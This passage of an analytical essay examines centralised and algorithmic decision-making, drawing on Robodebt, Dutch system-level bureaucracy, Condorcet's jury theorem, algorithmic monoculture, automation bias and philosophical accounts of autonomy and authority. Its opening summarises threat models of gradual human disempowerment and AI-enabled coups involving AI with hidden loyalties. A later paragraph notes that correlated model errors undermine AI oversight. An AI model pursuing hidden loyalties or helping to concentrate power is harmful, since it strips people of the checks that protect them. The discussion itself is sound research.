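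*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does these things more cheaply, institutions that rely on it will outcompete those that don't, and people will lose influence even if no machine ever tries to seize power. Losses in one area also make the others harder to defend. For instance, people who no longer earn wages have less money to influence politics, and a government that depends less on them has less reason to protect their incomes. The paper argues that this loss of influence could be permanent.

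The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. Capable advisers could then warn people that they were losing control, and people could vote and invest accordingly. Whether that is enough depends on coordination. A company's loyal AI might correctly warn that replacing all the company's staff would be bad for society, but also that its rivals will do it anyway. Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument that people will lose control. Most neither work nor fight, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, so votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes count only while those in power have to respect them.

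### What rulers need from other people

Even a dictator depends on others to carry out orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can also delay, leak or resign, and workers can strike. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check, especially if it were loyal to one person. They want developers and governments to make sure such systems obey the law and contain no hidden loyalties.

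No government can yet replace its army with software, but some already use AI to control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) matched reports of unrest in China with government purchasing records and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Weather affects whether people go out to protest, so the researchers used it to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. The firms that won the contracts then developed more software for both the state and private customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

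This is good evidence that surveillance helps rulers keep order, but weaker evidence that it lets them do so with fewer people, because police officers still have to act on what the cameras show. The technology may let a small loyal force do the work of a large one whose loyalty is less certain, but testing that would require records of how many officers each city employed and what they did.

### Albania's AI minister

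Rulers can also present a machine as a check on themselves. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI minister, Diella, and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight Diella would have or how it would prevent manipulation.

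An automated system has no relatives to favour when it assesses bids, which is a real advantage in a country with a long record of corrupt tenders. But people still have to write the criteria for a good bid, choose the documents the system reads and decide when to update it. The state's information technology agency developed Diella with help from Microsoft. The decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with a politician. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concern the two officials and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella.

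A company that loses a tender to a rival with influence over a minister can at least accuse the minister. If Diella ranks the bids, the company needs to see the criteria, the data and the record of changes to tell whether it lost fairly. It also needs someone outside the government who can overturn the result.

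## What happens to discretion and error when one system decides for everyone

Whoever writes the criteria for a system like Diella decides thousands of cases in advance. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how power over individual cases in Dutch government moved from the officials who met the public to the people who designed the software. A mistake in the design could then affect everyone the agency dealt with.

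### From the counter to the design office

Officials at the Dutch education ministry used to judge each application for a student grant individually. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also had wide *discretion*, or room to decide by their own judgement, and did not always use it well. A girl could get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

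The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But printing standard letters required standard categories, which required standard ways of assessing students and collecting information. By the early 1980s, officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person considered the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, so the agency no longer needed staff to type it in.

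Bovens and Zouridis call an agency that has reached this last stage a *system-level bureaucracy*. The handling of speeding fines in the Netherlands changed in the same way. A police officer who stopped a driver could let them off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras recorded most offences, a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

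The designers who turned the law into software still exercised discretion, because they had to define vague terms and decide which records to link. In practice they were making policy, though they had no recognised right to do so. In the student grants system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. Their reading applied to every student, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only the students whose files they handled.

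Bovens and Zouridis argue that large central agencies gain the most from automating, since they handle so many similar cases, and that automation then increases the pressure to centralise and standardise further. Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies that applied detailed laws to routine cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Officials in many organisations had little freedom even before computers. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, describe a traditional bureaucracy as a machine made of people, none of whom can determine what the whole does.

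### What a central office can see

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that a central authority has to simplify a society before it can understand that society well enough to govern. He called the result *legibility*. States gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and measures, and drew maps of who owned each field, so that officials who had never visited a village could tax it.

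Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the eighteenth century, foresters who wanted a predictable income from timber replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees did well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species that had kept the soil healthy but had not appeared in their accounts.

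Scott thought governments needed to simplify. A benefits office can't record everything about a claimant's life, and a tax office has good reason to record only what somebody earned in a year. Simplification becomes dangerous when officials treat the record as complete, or use a figure collected for one purpose to settle a different question, as Australia's government did with annual incomes.

### Robodebt

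Australia pays lower benefits to people who earn more than a certain amount in a fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the totals that employers had given the tax office. If the figures did not match, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or simply agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the job.

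Suppose a student works full-time for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She reports all this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she seems to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight instead of A$500. The system therefore claims back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

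The benefit rates here are invented, but similar things happened to real people. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Deanna Amato had worked full-time for six months and then become a student, and the system spread her earnings over the whole year. The test case she brought in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. The article also reports that, among people who had any earnings, at most about 10% of those on the main benefits and less than 3% of those on youth payments earned a stable amount throughout the year. Averaging therefore misstated almost everyone's fortnightly earnings, though some people ended up owing less than they should have.

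The department used to check such mismatches by hand, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious out of about 300,000 a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under the new scheme, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, almost 40 times as many. It stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to find evidence from several years earlier.

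One of them, whom Glenn calls Mr S, was a security guard who worked irregular shifts and said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, not realising that the system would average it. The system then calculated a debt of A$3,777.43. The department told him to provide payslips, but his employer had gone out of business. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

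Australia later held a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, contains its main findings. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme's pilot had already suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after being accused under the scheme of owing money. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

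Victims also sued for compensation. A first settlement paid them about A$112 million in 2022. They challenged it after more evidence emerged, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement worth another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. With legal and administrative costs, the government may pay up to A$548.5 million under the second settlement, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

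### How much of this was the software's fault

Averaging was unlawful whether software or staff did it, and for a year the department's staff applied it by hand. According to Glenn, they used the same approach on 100,000 cases from July 2015, before the online system was ready. Requiring recipients to disprove a debt was also a policy decision, which the software only carried out.

Politics and dishonesty kept the scheme going. The department responsible for social security law had advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues in that department while they were preparing the proposal, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017. The anti-corruption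 commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Glenn had accepted in his report that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. That conclusion deserves little weight because officials had withheld important evidence from his office, but his case studies are still useful.

When every investigation took up an officer's time, the department had good reason to pursue only the mismatches most likely to be real debts. Automated reviews took very little staff time, so it could pursue nearly every mismatch, including the weak ones. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission concluded that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". Glenn points out that everyone who responded during the manual year had spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation and make a judgement.

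The department could have automated the scheme without giving up its investigations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* identifies the first difference in the new scheme as a change in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it would act on. Glenn found that the software could calculate a debt correctly if somebody entered the person's actual earnings for each fortnight. A lawful version could have sent the letters and done the sums automatically while officers kept collecting payroll records. It would have handled fewer cases and saved less money, and saving money was the scheme's main purpose.

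Scott thought the worst planning disasters also required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. Australia had elections, courts and a free press, which ended Robodebt, but only after four years. The people it pursued were mostly poor, and many faced debt collectors before they understood what they were accused of. The scheme would probably have ended sooner if it had averaged the incomes of company directors instead.

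### Many judgements or one

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave a general reason to prefer many judgements to one. His *jury theorem* applies to a group voting on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority, because most of its members are unlikely to be wrong at the same time.

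The table compares groups whose members are each right 60% of the time with groups whose members all follow one adviser who is right 85% of the time.

| Size of group | Members judge independently | Everyone follows the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 85% |
| 11 | 75% | 85% |
| 27 | 86% | 85% |
| 101 | 98% | 85% |

A small group makes better decisions by following the adviser, but a group of 27 or more does better by ignoring the adviser and voting. When everyone follows the adviser, adding members does not improve the group's decisions, because they all make the same mistakes.

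A large group can lose its advantage even if only a minority of its members copy one adviser. If 20 of the 101 members copy the adviser and the rest think for themselves, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If 40 copy the adviser, the figure drops to 85%, the same as if everybody copied. Whenever the adviser is wrong, all 40 of those votes are wrong, and 51 of the other 61 members have to be right to outvote them.

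If members are each right only 40% of the time, the theorem implies that a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time, so a large group with a common prejudice does worse than any of its members. The theorem also doesn't support the old Dutch grants office, because a single official decided each student's case without a vote. A student who got a careless official gained nothing from the good judgement of the others. If those officials had been right 60% of the time and software was right 85% of the time, students would have been better off with the software. Independent judgements help an individual only if several people consider the case together, or if someone who gets a bad decision can try elsewhere.

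### Refused by everyone

A loan applicant refused by one lender can usually try another. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, so out of a million good applicants, ten would be unable to borrow. If all five lenders use the same model, that number rises to 100,000, even though each lender's error rate is the same. If three lenders use one model and two use another, and the two models' mistakes are independent, it is 10,000.

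Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they often use the same credit records even when their software differs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and images. They found that some people got a wrong result from every system, and that improving individual systems seldom made this less common.

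When many decision-makers rely on the same system, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can harm the decision-makers themselves. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a slightly more accurate algorithm that both can use. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own evaluator might have noticed someone the algorithm had underrated. Under some conditions, each firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they end up with worse employees than if neither had switched. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey longer.

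However, monoculture can benefit applicants. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled markets with many firms and found that more applicants got their first choice when all the firms used the same algorithm. An applicant whom one firm ranked highly could expect offers from the others too, and choose among them. The number of jobs did not change, so applicants whom the shared algorithm underrated lost out. The firms also tended to hire less suitable people.

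Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Even unrelated models would probably agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, and so did the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

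Companies have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, so the figures may be out of date. If the trend has continued, the best systems now make fewer mistakes, but a second system would repeat a larger share of them. Applicants would still be safer with five lenders that each bought a leading model from a different company than with five that shared one model, though much less safe than the one-in-100,000 figure suggests.

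### Consistency and correction

Central systems can be defended well against some of these criticisms. Software cannot refuse a student a grant for arriving by car if it has no information about how she travels. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions followed the law much better when software fully supported officials. The literature review *Digital discretion* concludes that computerised decisions can strengthen ethical and democratic values, but can weaken professional values and the relationship between officials and the public.

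However, a system can apply a rule consistently and still be wrong. Robodebt applied the same wrong rule to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis warn that rigid rules can also be arbitrary, because they ignore circumstances that ought to matter. For example, a driver who could not have known the speed limit pays the same fine as one who ignored it.

The other part of the defence is that a central mistake can be easier to correct. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it cancelled every debt that relied on it. If a thousand officials had each been unfair in their own way, no single ruling could have corrected them all, and many victims would never have learned that others had fared better. The unfairness would also have been harder to prove, because an official's prejudice doesn't leave the evidence that a written rule does.

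This advantage depends on somebody finding the mistake and the authority admitting it. Mr S got his debt reduced to zero in January 2017, but this corrected only his result, and the department continued to average other people's incomes until 2019. The authority may also have strong reasons to defend the rule, because admitting a mistake that affects everybody is expensive. With only one system, nobody can compare its results with those of a neighbouring office that does things differently.

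The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and publish the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems. It wanted important tribunal decisions on social security to be easy to find, so that one person's successful appeal could help others. Bovens and Zouridis had suggested in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees online, 13 years before Robodebt began.

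### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many agencies have a person approve or change what the software proposes. This is meant to restore a second, independent judgement, but the reviewer usually sees the software's answer first and can be influenced by it. The Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept each grant decision were formally responsible for all of them. In the research that Bovens and Zouridis cite, most mistakes occurred when the software gave officials incomplete support, because they relied on it too much. A half-automated office may therefore make more mistakes than a fully automated one.

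Expertise only partly protects people from following a system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and the most experienced doctors both classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. The researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong, so the experiment shows how strongly doctors can defer to a system but not how often a real one would mislead them.

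Reviewers who disagree with the software can introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose the software decides 90 cases out of 100 correctly, and a reviewer reverses six of the ten mistakes but also nine of the correct decisions. The number of mistakes rises from ten to 13. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found something similar among American bail judges. When judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done. The other 10% did better, so some people have knowledge that the software lacks, but an agency can't assume that its reviewers are among them.

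Robodebt had reviewers too, with mixed results. The woman Glenn calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax records suggested that she had stayed all year, and the system calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract. An officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. Nine days later she received a letter from a debt collector. The debt fell to zero only after further complaints. According to a Centrelink employee whose account reached the minister in 2017, officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already provided.

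Another officer did much better with Ms D, a casual worker whose debt the system had put at A$2,203.24. She handed in her payslips, and a specialist recalculated the debt from her actual earnings as A$332.21. This review was useful because the specialist had information the system had not used, and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who has only the system's result and the data behind it can add much less. Agencies could also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's result, which would protect their independence but take almost as long as deciding the case by hand.

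Lack of time is the main obstacle to serious review. If the department had kept enough staff to investigate 20,000 cases a year, they could have examined only about one in 39 of the reviews it planned for 2016–17. Someone would have had to decide which cases staff should examine, and in a system-level bureaucracy the designers make that decision too.

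## What a person loses when a central system decides well

A system that chooses better for someone than she would herself, by her own standards, is harder to object to than one that invents debts or refuses good loan applicants. Suppose it has accurate information about what she enjoys, what she regrets and what she thinks she owes other people. It picks the job, flat and diet that suit her best, and she has no complaint about the results. Nobody has built such a system, but imagining one helps separate the objections that better technology could answer from those it could not.

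### Sparing people the trouble of thinking

In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville warned democratic countries about a mild form of despotism in *Democracy in America*. Roman emperors had unlimited power but could not manage the details of daily life, so their tyranny fell hard on a few people and missed most others. A modern government, he thought, could reach everyone, and he imagined it providing for people's security, supplying their needs and managing their main concerns. Parents do this too, but they prepare their children to grow up, whereas this government would keep its citizens in childhood and "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

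Tocqueville thought elections would help only a little. In his view, citizens want both to be led and to stay free, so they elect their guardians and console themselves that they chose them. He much preferred this to a ruler who answered to nobody. But he thought control over small matters was especially dangerous, because people meet it every day and gradually stop using their own will. He doubted that people who had lost the habit of running their own affairs could choose good rulers.

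That last argument is about error, so it doesn't apply to a system that decides well without voters. The remaining claim is that someone who never uses her own judgement is worse off even if she is content. Tocqueville asserts this more than he argues for it. He also offers no measurements to show that dependence spreads from small decisions to large ones. A woman who lets software plan her meals might instead use the time she saves to run for the town council.

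Tocqueville thought democracies needed an active and powerful government, and looked for ways to stop it from abusing its strength. He proposed giving some administrative work to bodies of private citizens, and relied on associations, courts and a free press to defend individuals.

### A kind master

For the philosopher Philip Pettit, the loss is one of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will, which he calls *non-domination*. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered, this slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted. Pettit says he is unfree throughout, because everything he does depends on his master's goodwill, and he has good reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. A law can restrict people without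 dominating them if they control it and can contest it.

On this view, who can change a system's choices matters more than how good those choices are. A woman who can switch off her planning software keeps the right to decide, but if the same software allocates her home and income and she cannot appeal, she is not free, however well it chooses. Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, so a machine with no will of its own may not dominate her, but the ministry or company that can rewrite its instructions does.

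Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible, since a large enough group of neighbours could always overpower someone. On their view, a slave whose master was certain never to interfere would have much less to complain about. But nobody can be certain what the owner of a system will do in ten years, so both sides have reason to want a way to appeal its decisions and a way to leave it.

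Pettit's objection can apply where Tocqueville's does not, and vice versa. Software does not dominate a user who can drop it at any moment, but she may still stop thinking for herself. The kind master's slave may make all his daily decisions and still be dominated.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI much more intelligent than people that acts in humanity's best interests. It would in effect place everyone under a *conservatorship*, in which a guardian makes decisions for somebody who can't make them in their own interest. People could then either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AI's decisions. Krook holds that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, and compares the opposite view to American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

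Douglass's answer shows that the slaveholders had their facts wrong, but it does not address someone who really is content. Krook adds that people without freedom cannot be truly happy, but this rules out the hard case by definition. His claim that nothing can compensate for the loss is also too strong for small decisions, since people give up some control for convenience every day. The comparison with conservatorship is more useful. Courts appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs, so a competent person keeps the right to decide even when someone else would decide better.

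### Standards that come from choosing

Another objection is that people form their standards partly by making choices. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use. Choices can also change what a person cares about. Suppose an 18-year-old wants a high salary above all. A system that applied this standard would send her to a bank. She instead takes a summer job in a hospital because it is near home, and discovers that she likes looking after people.

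A better system might predict how her values would change. But suppose she would end up glad of either career, because working at the hospital would lead her to value care and working at the bank would lead her to value winning. Her standards then can't settle which career is better, because they depend on which one she enters. If the system chooses for her, she will approve of either choice, so her approval won't be evidence that it chose well.

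*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into two parts, forming one's own values and having the competence to act on them. It suggests that people should at least be able to notice when their values shift, so that they can judge whether the change fits their deepest commitments. It cites an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. Participants' posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

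The study measured opinions soon afterwards, so it does not show a lasting change. Friends and books also change people's values without their noticing. But the result shows a weakness in the description of the hard case, because a system can satisfy someone's standards either by choosing better or by shifting her standards towards what it already offers. Asking her whether she was satisfied would not show which had happened. Buijsman and colleagues cite work by Kasirzadeh and Evans on how recommendation systems can shift users' standards by promoting polarising political content early on, so that users accept more of their later suggestions.

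### Raz's case for deference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority provides the best argument for letting the system decide. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On this *service conception*, an authority is legitimate for a person if she will probably act on the reasons she already has better by following its orders than by working things out herself. Raz's model is an arbitrator, who decides a dispute on the reasons that apply to the two sides. The two sides then act on the decision instead of reopening the argument.

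Treating the system's decision as one more opinion would waste much of its value. Suppose a driver picks the faster of two roads 70% of the time, software picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of trips. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will be right 80% of the time, and to reach 90% she has to follow the software on every trip.

Raz left open whether people should obey an order that is clearly wrong, but he pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal part, anyone can see that a whole-number total must be wrong. A total that is thousands out may look fine until somebody adds up the column again. Buijsman and colleagues think AI makes mistakes even harder to spot because it usually gives no sign that it is failing, whereas a radiologist can see when a patient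 breathes during a scan and pause the machine. The researchers suggest that AI systems warn users about cases unlike those in their training data.

Legitimacy on this account also varies from person to person. Route software might have authority over a visitor but not over a taxi driver who knows the city well enough to choose better routes. A central system that gives everyone the same instructions could therefore be legitimate for most people but not for the rest.

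Raz argued that better judgement does not entitle an authority to decide matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing friends is a plausible example, because someone whose friends were all picked by an expert might have better company but would miss much of the point of friendship.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz's account of authority. A financial expert may manage a person's savings better than she can, he argues, but this does not give the expert a right to order her about. If Darwall is right, Raz has explained only when it is wise to follow someone, and a central system would need something more, such as consent, before it could demand obedience.

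### A route, an operation and a vote

Route guidance passes Raz's test easily, because most drivers want to arrive and do not care who chose the route, though someone exploring the countryside might. Raz also counts people's obligations to one another among their reasons for acting. A controller who sent half the drivers down Pigou's slower road could therefore have legitimate authority even over those drivers, provided that everyone took a fair turn on it.

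A doctor or a program may estimate a patient's chances of survival much better than she can, but she also has to decide which risks are worth taking. Suppose surgery gives her an 80% chance of living ten years, and a drug gives her 75% with much less pain. Software with enough data about her might correctly predict that she would choose the drug. Her doctors should still ask her, and in most countries they must accept a competent adult's refusal even if they think it foolish. She can tell them to choose for her, but that is also her decision, and she can reverse it. If she is unconscious, she loses nothing when others act on a good prediction of her wishes, and this may be the best way to respect them.

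Voting is the hardest of these decisions to hand over. Software might match a citizen's values to a party better than she could, and she could take its advice as she might take a newspaper's. But a vote also gives her the same say as everyone else and lets citizens remove rulers they no longer trust. If software cast all the votes, citizens would lose that check on the people who controlled it, even if every vote perfectly reflected the voter's values.

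Raz's main test does not explain this, because it measures how well people act under an authority, not whether they had a say in it. Scott Hershovitz made this criticism in 2003. A defender could reply that voting falls under Raz's exception for matters people should decide for themselves. But the defence would then depend mostly on that exception, and Raz gave no simple rule for deciding what it covers.

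### Two readers and one book

A central system also has to serve many people at once. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that giving just two people one protected choice each can conflict with an outcome that everybody prefers. In his example, one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, has two possible readers, whom writers on the paradox call Prude and Lewd.

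| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that would be less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

A liberal would let each man decide whether to read the book himself if the other does not. Prude chooses not to read it, and Lewd chooses to read it. These choices rank Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Yet both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the rankings form a cycle, as the majority's did over the library, the park and the pool.

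Sen showed that this can happen under any procedure that accepts every possible set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people a protected choice. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides, proves that even one-way rights are enough, such as a right for Prude only to refuse the book and a right for Lewd only to read it.

A central optimiser that adds up everyone's satisfaction, giving each person some weight, will never give the book to Lewd, because both men would be more satisfied if Prude read it. Depending on the weights, it will either make Prude read the book or stop anyone from reading it. The first overrides Prude's protected choice and the second overrides Lewd's. Better data about how strongly they feel could change which man is overridden, but the optimiser would still override one of them.

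One way out is to let the two men make a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that they would agree that Prude should read the book. A deal respects their rights in a way that an order from the optimiser would not. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather put it down, because he likes it best when nobody reads it. Somebody would have to check that he kept reading, and it would be odd for a liberal to arrange that.

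Another option is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. The conflict arises here only because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If the optimiser counted only what each man wanted to read himself, Lewd would get the book. But it would then need a rule for telling nosiness from legitimate concern, because a wish that a neighbour would stop playing the drums at night is also about what somebody else does at home.

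A society could also hope that its members are tolerant enough that such rankings never arise. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) argues that Pettit's kind of freedom runs into a version of the same paradox, and that followers of Pettit can't easily rely on tolerance to escape it. That makes sense, because a freedom that lasts only while the neighbours have agreeable tastes is much like the freedom of a slave whose master is kind.

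Others dispute Sen's definition of liberty. Sen replied to two of them, Hillinger and Lapham, that they had not questioned the theorem itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 that rights should come first, so people would settle their own private matters and society would choose only among the remaining possibilities. Lewd would then read the book, although both men would have preferred another outcome. Under this proposal, a central optimiser would not be allowed to make some decisions, even when it could correctly calculate that everyone would prefer the result.

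### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions can lose legitimacy even as they improve. He defines an *algocracy* as a system of government that relies on algorithms to organise information and to structure and limit what people can do. He reasons that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that increasing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

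Danaher adapts his argument from David Estlund's criticism of *epistocracy*, rule by those who know most. Estlund argues that even if experts would make better decisions, other people may reasonably reject their rule unless it can be justified by reasons those people can follow. Danaher thinks algorithms may be even harder to follow than experts.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Unrelated products sit side by side, so workers can't find anything without the software's directions. The arrangement is efficient and everyone understands its purpose, but Danaher argues that understanding a system's purpose is not enough when a government uses force. A taxpayer whom an algorithm has picked out for investigation should be able to examine and challenge the factors it used, not just know that it is good at catching tax evaders.

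In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, given how opaque human decisions are. A judge, for example, may not know what caused her decision. Danaher had already accepted that people defer to experts they don't understand, but he considered this a compromise to overcome if possible. A judge must also usually give reasons that a higher court can reject, whether or not those reasons caused her decision. Software could meet a similar requirement if it gave reasons that a court could test.

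The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can make procedures fairer to minorities by limiting officials' discretion to act on their prejudices. He suggests that some unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that prefers human officials who favour it. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own prejudices into software. But he accepts that fairness and better results are reasons not to simply dismantle these systems.

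Danaher is pessimistic about the alternatives. If humans review the algorithms, most citizens will have to trust the few experts who understand them, which brings back epistocracy. If everyone has a personal AI to explain the government's AI, they will depend on whoever made it. Chatbots have since given many people such an assistant, but users still rely on the companies behind them. Danaher also notes that in chess teams of humans and computers, top-ranked players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. An assistant might therefore improve a person's decisions while reducing her part in them. He allows that a combination of remedies might work even if each fails alone.

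### Keeping a decision in practice

Danaher was mainly concerned with the people affected by decisions, whereas Buijsman and colleagues look at the professionals who use AI to make those decisions. NarxCare, for example, estimates whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers might be addicted. It can count painkillers bought for a pet, which a doctor can discover by talking to the patient. But although doctors formally keep the right to decide, those who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licences.

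The division of work can also protect a professional's judgement. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and an AI examined scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. Patients had further tests if either suspected cancer. This saved work and made the screening more sensitive, while the radiologist still judged every scan unaided. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI separate tasks like this, rather than having people correct a machine. They suggest regular practice without the AI where people must share a task with it. They also propose small interruptions that prompt users to reflect, to protect people's values, but acknowledge that this needs more testing.

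### When central control gives people more freedom

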